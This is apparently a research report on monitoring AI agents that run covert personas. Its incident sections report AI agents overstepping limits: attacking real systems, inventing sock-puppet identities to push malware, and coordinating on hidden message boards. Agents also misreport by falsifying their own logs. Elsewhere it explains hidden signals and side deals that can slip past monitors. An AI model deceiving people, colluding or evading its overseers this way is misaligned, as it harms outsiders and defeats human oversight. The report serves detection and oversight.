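# Detecting unsanctioned contact by AI agents that run covert personas

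## AI agents, covert personas and unsanctioned contact

A covert persona is an invented identity, with accounts and a history, that an organisation uses to communicate with people without revealing who it is. Intelligence services use personas to get close to people who hold secrets, and military units use them to spread messages while hiding their origin. Officers or contractors have usually operated these personas. AI agents, which are programs that use a large language model to plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little instruction along the way, can now write the messages and make some of the decisions.

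An agent that runs a covert persona has to lie to outsiders, meaning real people and systems outside the organisation that operates the agent. False statements that the mission's approvals permit are sanctioned deception. Unsanctioned contact is communication with outsiders, or with other agents through outside channels, that the approvals do not cover. The approvals make up the authorisation record, which states whom a persona may contact, for what purpose, through which channels, and what information and promises it may give. A monitor, human or automated, checks the agent's messages and actions against that record on behalf of the agent's overseers. The monitor cannot raise an alarm at every false statement, because the agent makes them routinely even when the operation is going to plan.

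### How a persona operation runs

Case officers, the intelligence officers who find and run human sources, follow an old sequence. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Mulligan (2026) lists the steps as spotting, assessing, developing, recruiting and handling. *The Digital Case Officer*, published in September 2025 by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy group, covers much the same stages and discusses what software could do at each.

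Spotting, or targeting, means finding people who have access to something the service wants and some reason to share it. Assessment means looking more closely at one of them for possible motives, such as being short of money, at odds with the government, or resentful of a superior. First contact comes next. In a fictional story that SCSP sets in 2028, a system named MARA picks out a researcher in a foreign ministry, codenamed ALMOND, and with an officer's permission writes to him on a technical message board as a fellow specialist would. Development is the slow building of rapport after first contact, which may take months of small talk. Recruitment happens when the service asks the person to pass on secrets. Until then, the target may think he has simply made a friend. Handling covers everything afterwards, including tasks, payments, advice on staying safe, and checks on whether the information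 is any good.

In the story, a human officer takes over after about a week, once ALMOND has offered a secure way to talk. The officer later meets him while posing as a corporate recruiter. Influence operations usually stop well short of this. Their personas choose an audience, post and reply, and they have more contacts than a case officer does but engage with each one less deeply.

Managed attribution, which means controlling what outsiders can learn about who is behind an account or connection, supports all of these stages. The technical traces have to match the persona's backstory, because even a good backstory is of little use if the account's internet connection leads back to a military base. SCSP argues that this has become much harder, since stored camera footage and old online traces can tie an alias to a real officer years later. Managed attribution also makes oversight harder. People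 who receive threats or improper promises from a persona cannot complain to the agency, because they do not know that one is involved, so overseers have to find such contact in their own logs.

### What the United States has asked for, and what others propose

In August 2025 The Intercept reported on a US Special Operations Command (SOCOM) wish list of technology that the command hopes to buy within five to seven years. For its influence operations abroad, SOCOM wants "agentic AI or multi-LLM agent systems with specialized roles", meaning several language-model agents that divide the work as a human team would. The system would collect and analyse what people are posting, then respond in line with the operation's aims. SOCOM also wants it to research the profiles and networks of people who try to discredit its messages, and to address tailored messages to those particular people or groups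 rather than to a general audience.

Dan Lessard, a SOCOM spokesman, told The Intercept that the Pentagon's rules require human oversight and decision-making for all such tools, and that the operations do not target the American public. The document is a request, so it shows what the command wanted in 2025 but is not evidence that anyone has built or fielded the tools.

SCSP writes about espionage, where the contact is closer. Its digital case officer would hold hundreds of conversations with possible sources at once, and SCSP urges the CIA and other services to begin pilot projects. A human would have to approve the decision to recruit and other risky steps. Before that point the AI could engage possible sources by itself, so most of the messages would be sent at the stage with the least human approval. SCSP is also inconsistent about how much of the job a machine can do. It says an algorithm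 cannot build the trust that leads someone to betray their country, but a few pages later it describes software building that trust with "superhuman patience".

Mulligan, a RAND researcher who served in the CIA from 2008 to 2014 and writes in his own name, gives AI a smaller part, in which it would mostly coach a human officer before a meeting. The exception is the walk-in, a stranger who turns up and offers secrets. Some of the best sources began as walk-ins, but most walk-ins are useless or worse, and some are dangles, sent by a hostile service. Mulligan suggests that an AI officer could handle the initial contact so that no human officer is exposed. He says he is describing what services ought to do, and he makes few claims about what they do now. He also gives a reason to doubt that text-based personas will keep their value. As persuasive machine-written messages multiply, it becomes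 rational to put less trust in anything that does not happen face to face.

Others want the United States to move faster. In *Channeling Augustus*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Yayboke proposes agents that help decide which audience receives a message and when, with humans in control at several points. Yayboke is also chief operating officer of FilterLabs.AI. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, reported that the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said his agency could not wait for a risk-free approach to new technology. Ratcliffe was speaking about emerging technology in general, so his remark is not evidence of AI-run personas. The CIA is also still recruiting people, and in 2026 it was taking in its largest class of operations officers in twenty years, according to Aaj Tak's Hindi-language report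 *CIA कर रही है 20 साल की सबसे बड़ी भर्ती*.

*The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes ECHOTRIBBLE, an American programme that has reached development but does not involve personas. Army Cyber Command intends to use it to send autonomous agents through an adversary's computer systems to find and "neutralize" targets.

### Reported use

Evidence of agents already working behind false identities comes from other countries and from private firms. The Indian Express' *Iran and China create first-of-their-kind autonomous AI influence campaigns*, published in September 2026, cites US officials and security researchers who say hundreds of agents opened fake social media accounts by themselves and ran them. These sources consider the Iranian and Chinese campaigns state-backed. The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in large cities, tagged journalists and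 politicians in their comments, and drew nearly 80,000 followers. The officials spoke anonymously, so outside readers cannot check much of this. Al Bayan's *الاستخبارات الأمريكية تفكك شبكة «وكلاء ذكاء اصطناعي» إيرانية على وسائل التواصل*, an Arabic account of the same disclosures, reports that the researchers consider the campaigns still fairly primitive.

Maor Sellek, co-founder of the Tel Aviv firm IntelEye, acknowledged in ynet's Hebrew report *צבאות הבוטים" של איראן וסין, החשש בארה"ב* that the firm bought about 10,000 accounts and let AI agents run about 1,000 of them. The accounts joined arguments about the Israeli election and tried to start conversations with users. Sellek calls it a defensive research experiment and concedes that the firm should have told the platforms. He also said that the model chose the topics and wording without direct human involvement. This makes oversight difficult,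 because if nobody has decided what a persona may talk about, a monitor has nothing to compare its messages with.

Other reports show AI in single stages of the work:

- Governments have used Anthropic's model Claude to select people for surveillance, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026).
- A group that Anthropic connects with Russian state espionage automated much of its phishing, the sending of deceptive messages to steal access. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) notes that across such operations people still set the targets.
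- In a commercial influence operation that Candid.Technology describes, Claude decided when fake political accounts would comment, like or share. Nobody has established a link to a state.
- Documents from the Chinese firm GoLaxy, the subject of a podcast by Lawfare, describe a system that builds psychological profiles and generates "resilient personas".

None of these reports describes an agent recruiting or handling a human source. They cover choosing targets, making first contact and posting publicly, and the effect of even these activities is uncertain. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) reports that Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, but leaves open whether such campaigns change public opinion. The proposals include building long-term rapport with a source, making the recruitment pitch and running the source.

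### Four kinds of unsanctioned contact

Suppose that an agent runs a persona named Nora Weiss, a freight consultant. Its authorisation record allows it to contact three managers at a shipping company, on one networking site and by e-mail, to learn about cargoes that evade sanctions. The record also allows it to claim to work for a fictitious consultancy and to offer a modest fee for market reports.

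Coordination means arranging unapproved joint action with other agents or outsiders. For example, on a trade forum, the agent behind Nora comes across an account that another AI agent evidently runs, and the two agree to vouch for each other's identities.

Exfiltration is the movement of protected information to a party not cleared to have it. The agent does this when it tries to impress one of the managers by telling him that a customs official at his port already sends reports to the agent.

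A hidden signal is information in a message that only a prepared recipient can read. For example, the agent's persona Nora posts what looks like an ordinary weekly list of freight rates, but a recipient who knows the code can tell from the order of the ports which manager the agent is about to recruit.

A side deal is an unauthorised or unreported promise, exchange or understanding with an outsider. For example, a manager asks an agent for help with his brother's visa. The agent promises to help in return for a cargo list, but mentions only the list in its report.

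An exchange can involve more than one kind of unsanctioned contact. If the agent had traded the customs official's name for the cargo list, that would be both exfiltration and a side deal. The kinds are still worth separating because they leave traces in different places. Coordination may show in who talks to whom and when, exfiltration in what a message contains, and a side deal in the difference between what the agent agreed to and what it reported. A hidden signal may leave nothing that an ordinary reader would notice.

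### True breaches and permitted lies

The monitor's job is to distinguish authorised contact from unauthorised contact, which is a separate question from whether a statement is honest. For example, Nora could send the managers an honest message without authorisation, or a dishonest one with it.

| | Within the approvals | Outside the approvals |
|---|---|---|
| True statement | "This freight report came out yesterday." | "A customs official at your port already sends me reports." |
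| False statement | "I work for a small consultancy." | "I am a journalist," when nobody has approved that cover. |

A perfect lie detector would block the false sentence about the consultancy, even though the whole operation depends on it, and allow the true one about the customs official, even though it could get him killed. It would be right to block the sentence about the journalist, but only by luck, since it would also block an approved cover.

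An agent with permission to deceive a shipping manager must still be as honest as usual with its own side, including the officer in charge. If it promised a visa but reports that it promised nothing, no mission approval can excuse the false report.

Some messages do not fit neatly into any of the four cells. Suppose one manager's father has died and the agent sends the manager a warm letter of condolence. Every sentence may be true, and the manager is on the approved list. But SCSP names exploiting a personal tragedy as a tactic that an AI might choose and an ethical case officer would reject. If the record lists people, channels and topics but not tactics, even a capable monitor cannot tell whether the letter is allowed.

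### Three causes

The disclosure about the customs official could come about in quite different ways.

The agent may be too eager to complete its task. If it has been told to win the manager's trust, it may share a secret because doing so helps win trust. SCSP has a similar worry about an AI that pretends to be in love with a target, or exploits his emotional weak spots, because that is the fastest way to recruit him. An agent can do this without rebelling if it pursues its goal and gives too little weight to its limits. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that AI systems have knowingly attacked systems that were not their intended targets, and the incidents of 2026 include agents that unexpectedly broke into computers. Such cases make overreach more than a theoretical worry, though they don't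 by themselves establish why an agent overreached.

The agent may instead have a goal of its own. It might name the official because it wants the manager to owe it a favour, for a purpose unrelated to cargoes. Mulligan discusses AI systems whose goals differ from the ones their makers tried to give them, and notes that serious researchers increasingly study the possibility. He treats it as a matter for the future and offers no example from persona work. The evidence for this cause is the weakest of the three and would be the hardest to collect, since an agent with such a goal would have a reason to hide it.

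Alternatively, the manager may work for a hostile service and have coaxed the name out of the agent, or planted instructions in a document that he asked it to read. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, warned in The Intercept that researchers have repeatedly shown how easy it is to compromise agents and divert their behaviour. A persona agent is unusually open to this because its work consists of reading and answering messages from strangers. Mulligan's AI officer for walk-ins would be more exposed still, because hostile services hide their dangles among walk-ins.

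The overseers' response depends on whether the agent was over-eager, had goals of its own, or was manipulated. An over-eager agent needs narrower instructions and a different measure of success. If the agent has goals of its own, the same model may be running dozens of other personas, and the overseers need to stop all of them. If the agent was manipulated, they urgently need to cut off the manager and work out what he has learned.

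The message reads the same whatever led the agent to send it, so the monitor has to look at what came before and after. An over-eager agent may well list the disclosure in its report as a success. A manipulated agent will often have made the disclosure just after the outsider asked for something, though genuine sources ask for things too. The causes can also overlap, since a manager who knows that an agent badly wants their trust can manipulate it more easily.

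## What agents' unsanctioned contact looked like in 2026

The fullest public records of AI agents contacting outsiders without approval come from tests of hacking skill. In the summer of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents under test had reached real people, real systems or one another in ways nobody had approved. None of these agents was running a persona for a military or intelligence service, and none had permission to deceive a real person. But some invented people, argued under false names and recruited other agents, so the records give some idea of what unsanctioned contact looks like and who tends to notice it.

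### Two invented programmers

AISI is a research organisation inside the British government that tests new AI models. Some of its tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to break in and find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs, across seven models, that its staff carried out to compare an older range with a newer one. The staff gave the agents access to the open internet so they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

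Between 25 and 28 July 2026, in 10 of the runs, agents took what AISI counts as 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These proportions can't be treated as general rates, because most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single agent.

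That agent, which ran on Mythos 5, wrongly concluded that an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers publish and review code, was connected to its test. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) traces the mistake to a domain name that the agent saw in the test environment and again in the developer's e-mail address. The agent was trying to get harmful code into the project, but only the maintainer, the person who decides what goes into a project, could accept the change. So the agent researched the people behind the project and opened an account under the name miraholt31.

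Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, had been turned down for more than 20 internships and was looking for projects to help with when he read the proposed change and posted a warning that it hid malware. Reuters reported his account in an article that Carrier Management (2026) republished. The miraholt31 account replied that the change was harmless. A second account, using the name Lena Brandt and supposedly run by an engineer in Germany, then agreed that the code was clean and urged the maintainer to accept it.

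The same agent ran both accounts. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report that includes a summary of the agent's reasoning. The agent planned to post Brandt's comment a few minutes after its own rebuttal so that the comment "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The first account then publicly thanked the second for its independent verification. Either comment alone could pass for an ordinary user's remark, and only the agent's reasoning shows why they were posted a few minutes apart.

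When Demir did not back down, the agent edited its earlier work to look harmless and, according to SC Media, said the harmful part was left over by accident from private testing. It considered starting again with a new identity. It also e-mailed developers under invented names and sent them files through an online transfer service. In the same set of runs, GitHub suspended an agent's account, and the agent appealed the suspension.

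This looks much like the early work of a case officer, who spots and assesses people before making first contact, but the agent went straight to pressure instead of slowly building rapport. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task, which fits an over-eager agent better than one with a goal of its own.

### Messages left for other agents

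AISI was testing the agents separately, but one of them left public messages on GitHub offering to work with any other agent that had the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and material. Later agents found the messages and used what it had left. SC Media adds that agents shared GitHub accounts and used one repository (a folder for a project's files) as a message board.

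According to the diagram that Willison reproduces, the agent behind miraholt31 also posted a message disguised as one from an automated system, falsely telling the next AI agent that the project had approved the change. A monitor that checks only what an agent tells people would miss this kind of lie.

One contact involved agents from different companies. OpenAI (2026) reports that Sol reused a GitHub token, a sort of digital key, that another developer's agent had left where anyone could find it. Neither company nor AISI had arranged this. OpenAI's account leaves open whether Sol had also read the offers of collaboration, but it would not have needed them to use the token. One agent can pick up something useful that another has left in a public place without the two exchanging messages.

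### What gave the agents away

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Staff began reviewing its activity within minutes and soon found the proposed change on GitHub. Within about an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines. Over the following hours and days, they reviewed all the runs with automated scans of the transcripts and had experts read them.

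The alert was therefore triggered by the route the data took, not by anything the agent had said to anyone. By then, some of the unsanctioned activity was up to three days old. If the agent had not used Tor, AISI might have learned of the activity much later, perhaps from GitHub or from Demir. AISI acknowledges that it had no live monitoring of the agents' actions during the test, and that such monitoring might have stopped them earlier. It is now adding it.

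Meanwhile, people on GitHub were dealing with the agent without AISI's help. The maintainer rejected the change "for security reasons", but Demir's warning had nearly failed. Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing somebody unfairly. He was sure only after he ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Anthropic's Claude for a second opinion. AISI describes the margin between failure and success as narrow in several of its cases.

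Demir also never saw through the personas, and he believed his opponent was a human hacker until AISI contacted him. He could win the argument because he could examine a piece of code, and the result didn't depend on who had written it. If the two accounts had been used to seek only his trust or some information, he would have had nothing comparable to test.

AISI told OpenAI about Sol's actions on 3 August, six days after the alert, and disclosed the incident publicly on the next day.

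### What the instructions left out

Whether the agents broke any rules is disputed. The task prompt named the simulated networks they could attack and several systems they could not. OpenAI says AISI intended everything outside the cyber range to be off limits. But nobody had specified what the agents could and could not do on the open internet, or told them to avoid social engineering, which means manipulating people to get access to something. AISI says the need for such instructions had not been clear with earlier models.

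AISI published the prompt in full. After reading it, the security writer Bruce Schneier concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) that the models found loopholes in the rules without breaking them, and he compared them to a genie. He has a point about the wording, but AISI has good reason to call the contact unsanctioned, since nothing in the instructions covered writing to a stranger under a false name. Schneier and AISI differ over whether to read the instructions as a list of what is forbidden, which would allow anything not mentioned, or as a list of what is permitted, which would rule out everything else.

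AISI also probably made matters worse by mistakenly giving agents on the harder range the instructions for the easier one in a number of runs. Those agents wrongly concluded that they could not succeed without leaving the intended scope. A near-impossible task may well push a model towards more extreme measures. But the mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs agents did the same with all the instructions they needed. AISI accepts that its choices helped to make the incident possible. Willison goes further and finds the behaviour entirely unsurprising, given open internet access and disabled filters.

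What the agent believed is less clear. In its reasoning, it sometimes treated the people it wrote to as real and sometimes as part of the test, and in August AISI called the picture mixed. In October AISI (2026) announced a follow-up on the model's alignment, meaning whether it reliably acts as intended and respects its limits. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation and observed what Mythos 5 did there. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar problems, though less prominently.

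The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) describes tests in which researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its own actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. In some versions, they edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model attacked just as often.

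The new experiments were simulations, so models were right when they described their targets as simulated, even if their reasons were bad. This limits what the experiments can show about behaviour towards real people, but Järviniemi and colleagues argue that evaluators should still treat such attacks as important evidence. They also warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. A monitor that reads an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers, may find a sincere-sounding explanation of why the contact harms nobody, but that explanation is weak evidence of whether anyone authorised the contact.

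AISI said in August that it planned an independent review with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and that the two were still working out the review's scope. METR does not appear to have published the results yet.

### A message board among OpenAI's agents

METR did publish an investigation of a much larger case that month. In July OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, intended to work in isolation, on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which each agent tries to break into a piece of software. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, where they sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Roughly 700 of these agents later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

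Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had a copy of the board and around 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. There was too much to read, so they had AI agents do most of the analysis, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. The broad findings are well supported, but many of the smaller figures are estimates.

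The board began with agents whose tasks were accidentally impossible. While looking for a way to cheat, they noticed traces of other agents in an internal service that supplied them all with software, and one of them began leaving messages there. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. At first they mostly asked for help. Later they shared ideas, especially for tricking the program that scored their work. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this and seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

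The agents also organised themselves. One handed out hundreds of assignments, which METR estimates was about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with it. Agents used words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with one another, but they still sometimes came into conflict.

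Some agents worked as recruiters. They looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks but would teach the group something. METR found that recruiters sometimes applied considerable pressure. Several agents gave up their own chance of success for the sake of others, which does not fit well with the idea of an over-eager agent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they thought the research would be broadly useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

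The messages METR quotes are in clipped but readable English, often with the names of the sender and recipient. Anyone who opened the right part of the service could have followed much of the conversation. The agents' own records were less reliable. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, all on a small scale, and could not rule out having missed others. An overseer who wants to know whom an agent contacted therefore needs a record that the agent cannot change.

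It is less clear when OpenAI's staff noticed the board. METR does not address the question because its investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, but it cites a presentation in which OpenAI said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. *Seven hundred AIs hacked Hugging Face for nothing* (2026), a post on a personal blog, gives more detail but deserves more caution than METR's report. According to the post, the agents' traffic brought down the shared service on 4 July, which set off a security alert. Staff reportedly rebuilt the service on 8 July, wiping an earlier board, and agents set up a new one the same day.

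If this is right, the first warning was an overloaded machine, at least a month after the first boards appeared. Staff then removed a channel they may not have known existed, and it was back within hours. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, when the company cut off the agents' access to its systems. Activity had already fallen the day before because many of the agents' runs had stopped, for reasons METR could not establish.

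### Anthropic's search through old transcripts

Anthropic's experience shows how hard it can be to find such cases afterwards. Anthropic (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, all built by the same partner. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope.

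- Mythos 5 opened an account with a disposable e-mail address and published a harmful package in a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security vendor's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, in four separate runs.
- An internal research model broke into third-party accounts, and stopped once it realised that they were real.
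- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, after it had been unable to abort its task.

In all four incidents, each run involved a single instance of Claude working alone. Anthropic reports that none of these instances tried to contact other agents, hide evidence or pursue a goal beyond the assigned task. The cases at AISI and OpenAI differ sharply in this respect. The four incidents also involved hardly any conversation with people.

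Anthropic found the first three incidents by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July. It believed the transcripts covered every cyber evaluation in which Claude could have had internet access. But to save time it had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic's staff noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then scanned the missing set and found the January incident, about seven months after it happened.

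It then searched a much larger set of roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed these in a second pass. The search found the same four incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on one Claude model's judgement of other Claude models' work, and the first pass would have missed any contact that left no trace of internet access.

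Anthropic has also withdrawn part of its original explanation. In July it suggested that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated, as Claude repeatedly stated in its reasoning. The company now thinks that this reasoning was biased towards that conclusion, and that it should not have relied on the model's own account of its beliefs. It reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Mythos 5 stood down only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous, which is a little more encouraging than AISI's result with edited summaries. Authorisation is closer to what concerns a persona's overseers, and Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

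Anthropic has since tested which of its monitors would have caught the incidents, with mixed results. It has also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, which had not yet taken place when Anthropic published its own findings. METR will have access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. This access will last eight weeks, with an option to extend.

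### How the contacts came to light

These contacts were easier to notice because none of the agents was on a persona mission. An agent taking a hacking test has no reason to write to a software maintainer, so a single message to one shows that something has gone wrong. A persona agent, by contrast, routinely writes to strangers under a false name. Its managed attribution may route traffic through Tor or something similar, so the alert that exposed the agents at AISI would either go off constantly or be switched off. Anthropic's first pass would not help either, because every transcript would contain signs of internet access. Even a shared message board could be legitimate in an operation like the one SOCOM has asked for, where several agents divide the work.

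However, an intelligence service might watch a few valuable personas far more closely than these organisations watched their tests. The delays below reflect weak monitoring as well as the difficulty of detecting unsanctioned contact.

| Kind of contact | Who or what detected it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Invented programmers press a maintainer to accept code | Demir and the maintainer, on GitHub; separately, AISI's alert on Tor traffic | Demir warned others within the 34.5 hours of AISI's timeline; AISI's alert came up to three days after the activity began |
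| Public offers of collaboration to other agents on GitHub | AISI's review of all runs after the Tor alert | Up to three days before the alert, plus the time the review took |
| Sol reuses a token left by another developer's agent | The same AISI review | OpenAI learned of it nine days after the evaluation began |
| Message boards among OpenAI's agents, from May | Possibly nobody at first; an outage set off a security alert on 4 July, according to a personal blog | At least a month |
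| OpenAI's agents use a new board and attack Hugging Face, 8–13 July | Hugging Face cut off the attack; METR did not examine when OpenAI noticed the board | Five days from the first message to the cut-off |
| Claude breaks into outside systems, first three incidents | Anthropic's scan of about 141,000 transcripts | Found only after the runs had ended; disclosed on 30 July |
| Claude breaks into outside systems, January 2026 | Anthropic's staff, who noticed missing transcripts and scanned them | About seven months |

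## What a persona is authorised to do, and who can check

Police forces and armies have long had written rules on what their people may say under a false name, to whom and for how long. The rules are meant for human officers who deal with a few people at a time, so they do not fully fit AI agents. But they show which questions someone has to answer before a covert contact begins, and a monitor can compare an agent's messages with the answers.

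### Rules for undercover officers

The U.S. Department of Justice's *The Attorney General's Guidelines on Federal Bureau of Investigation Undercover Operations*, which John Ashcroft issued as attorney general, contains some of the most detailed public rules. The head of an FBI field office must approve each undercover operation in writing. An application sent to headquarters must describe the cover, the suspected crime, any people the FBI already knows to be involved, the length and cost of the operation, and the basis for any inducements. Approval lasts up to six months. A field office can renew its own approval once, and after a year the operation needs approval from headquarters.

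Some false statements by undercover FBI officers need higher-level approval than others. The head of the field office can allow an officer to lie about his own identity or about who owns a front company. The decision goes to headquarters if the officer will pose as a lawyer, doctor, clergyman or journalist and there is a significant risk that somebody will confide in him in that role. Headquarters also decides on untrue statements about what a third person has done, if they are made without that person's knowledge or consent. A committee of FBI staff and Justice Department lawyers reviews these proposals first. It can recommend approval only by consensus, and an unresolved disagreement can go as far as the attorney general.

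The FBI also limits what an officer may offer someone to commit a crime. The person must be able to see that the activity is illegal, the offer must be justifiable for that kind of crime, and there must be reason to expect that it will reveal illegal activity. Normally there must also be some sign that the person is already inclined to commit such a crime. These conditions are meant to prevent entrapment, which matters little to a spy who wants a foreign official to break his own country's secrecy laws. But an intelligence service can still borrow the practice of deciding the kind and size of an offer before anyone makes it.

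Before the operation starts, a supervisor discusses the expected conduct with the officer. The head of the field office then reviews the officer's conduct from time to time and reports anything impermissible to headquarters. An officer who thinks he has to do something illegal that nobody foresaw must make every effort to get authorisation first. He may act without it only if there is an immediate and grave threat to life, safety or property. His superiors can then authorise the act retroactively.

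The U.S. Department of Justice makes an exception for online work. If an officer would lose his credibility or permanently lose the contact by breaking off, the field office can let him keep writing for up to 30 days while it prepares an application. During that time he must accurately record every online communication, avoid meeting the subject in person, and keep his online profile as limited as he can.

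Parts of these rules make sense only when contacts happen at a human pace. An investigation generally becomes an undercover operation after more than three substantive contacts with the people under investigation. A contact is substantive if it includes information of investigative interest. Several e-mails can count as one contact, depending on how far apart they are and whether the topic changes. An earlier version, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Guidelines on FBI Undercover Operations* (1992), simply counted contacts and had no note about e-mail. An AI agent could pass the three-contact threshold with hundreds of people in a day, so its overseers would do better to treat every persona as an operation from its first message.

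In Britain, the Home Office's *Covert Human Intelligence Sources revised code of practice* (2022) covers sources who build or use a relationship covertly to obtain information, including undercover police. A designated authorising officer must believe that the contact is necessary and proportionate. The authorisation covers only the described conduct for the described investigation, and the source must know its limits. The authorising officer also decides how often to hold formal reviews. Between reviews, an official called the controller audits the casework to check that the source stays within the approvals. Anyone who wants to change what the source does must go back to the authorising officer, who records the reasons for agreeing or refusing. Buckinghamshire Council's *Covert Surveillance Policy and Procedure* adds that the source's handler must tell the controller about any concerns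 over the source's personal circumstances that might affect the risk assessment or the source's conduct, safety or welfare.

Two Home Office rules would matter a good deal for AI personas. First, an undercover officer may need authorisation just to build a cover identity, if he deceives people along the way. A persona that spends months making friends to look real is already in contact with outsiders, even if none of them is a target. Second, one authorisation can cover several sources only if their activities, their subjects, the likely intrusion and the risks are the same, so a service that ran a hundred personas against a hundred different people would need close to a hundred authorisation records.

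Some evidence suggests that organisations can keep to rules like these. The U.S. Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Compliance with the Attorney General's Investigative Guidelines* (2005) reported comparatively few breaches of the undercover guidelines, but many deficiencies in the FBI's handling of informants. This may be because undercover officers are law-enforcement employees, while informants have interests of their own. If so, the finding is only partly reassuring, because overseers cannot yet be sure which of the two an AI agent resembles.

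None of the FBI rules would bind an agent that spies abroad. The 1992 version explicitly excluded the FBI's foreign intelligence and counterintelligence work, and Ashcroft's version applies to criminal and terrorism investigations. The equivalent rules for foreign espionage are mostly secret, so this report uses the police rules as a model for what an authorisation record might contain.

### Approving messages in advance

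The American military has called its influence operations military information support operations. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Military Information Support Operations*, each programme must set out at least its objectives, its audiences, the themes to stress and avoid, how it will attribute and deliver its messages, who approves them and who pays. The secretary of defense approves the programmes that regional commanders submit with their plans. Military units then prepare series, which are sets of messages and actions aimed at one audience for one objective. The commander of the unit that produces a series approves it first, and staff officers then pass it up to whichever level gives final approval.

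Approval before release works for leaflets, broadcasts and prepared posts, because somebody can read the final wording. It would not work for a conversation, because the agent writes something new whenever the other person replies. A commander could approve the first message to a shipping manager, but could not approve the fortieth without reviewing each message during the conversation. A list of themes to avoid is still useful, because a monitor can check any message against it.

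Outsiders can see only part of the current rules. The U.S. Department of Defense's instruction, *Military Information Support Operations (MISO)* (2016), is a controlled document. According to the U.S. Air Force (2016), national authorities normally hold final approval of themes but usually delegate it to a regional or task-force commander. More recently, the Department of War's *Changing the Term Military Information Support Operations Back to Psychological Operations* restored the older name and called for instructions to be updated by the end of fiscal year 2026. Some details in the Joint Chiefs' publication, which The Black Vault's *JP 3-13.2, Military Information Support Operations* dates to November 2014, may therefore be out of date.

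### The Digital Case Officer checkpoints

SCSP, whose paper proposed the digital case officer, would reserve four kinds of decision for humans:

- the final choice of a person to target
- the formal decision to recruit someone
- giving a recruited source a high-risk task
- any other action that carries significant legal, diplomatic or moral risk.

Choosing a target, recruiting him and giving him a dangerous task are fairly distinct events, so a service could build software that stops at each one until an officer signs off. Actions with significant moral risk are harder to control this way, because somebody has to recognise the risk during the conversation. SCSP suggests a console that alerts an officer when the AI detects something that needs approval. This relies on the agent to detect when it is overreaching, and an over-eager agent is ill-suited to that. A monitor with its own copy of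 the authorisation record would be better at detecting overreach.

SCSP also wants the system to log every message, recommendation and action, with a short rationale that the target cannot see. In its example, the AI notes that it reassured the target about payment because he seemed hesitant about money. This note gives a reason the message might work but doesn't show whether anyone had authorised it. The log would be more useful if the agent also had to cite the entry in the authorisation record that it relied on. The monitor could then check whether that entry covers the message, without having to trust the agent's account of its motives.

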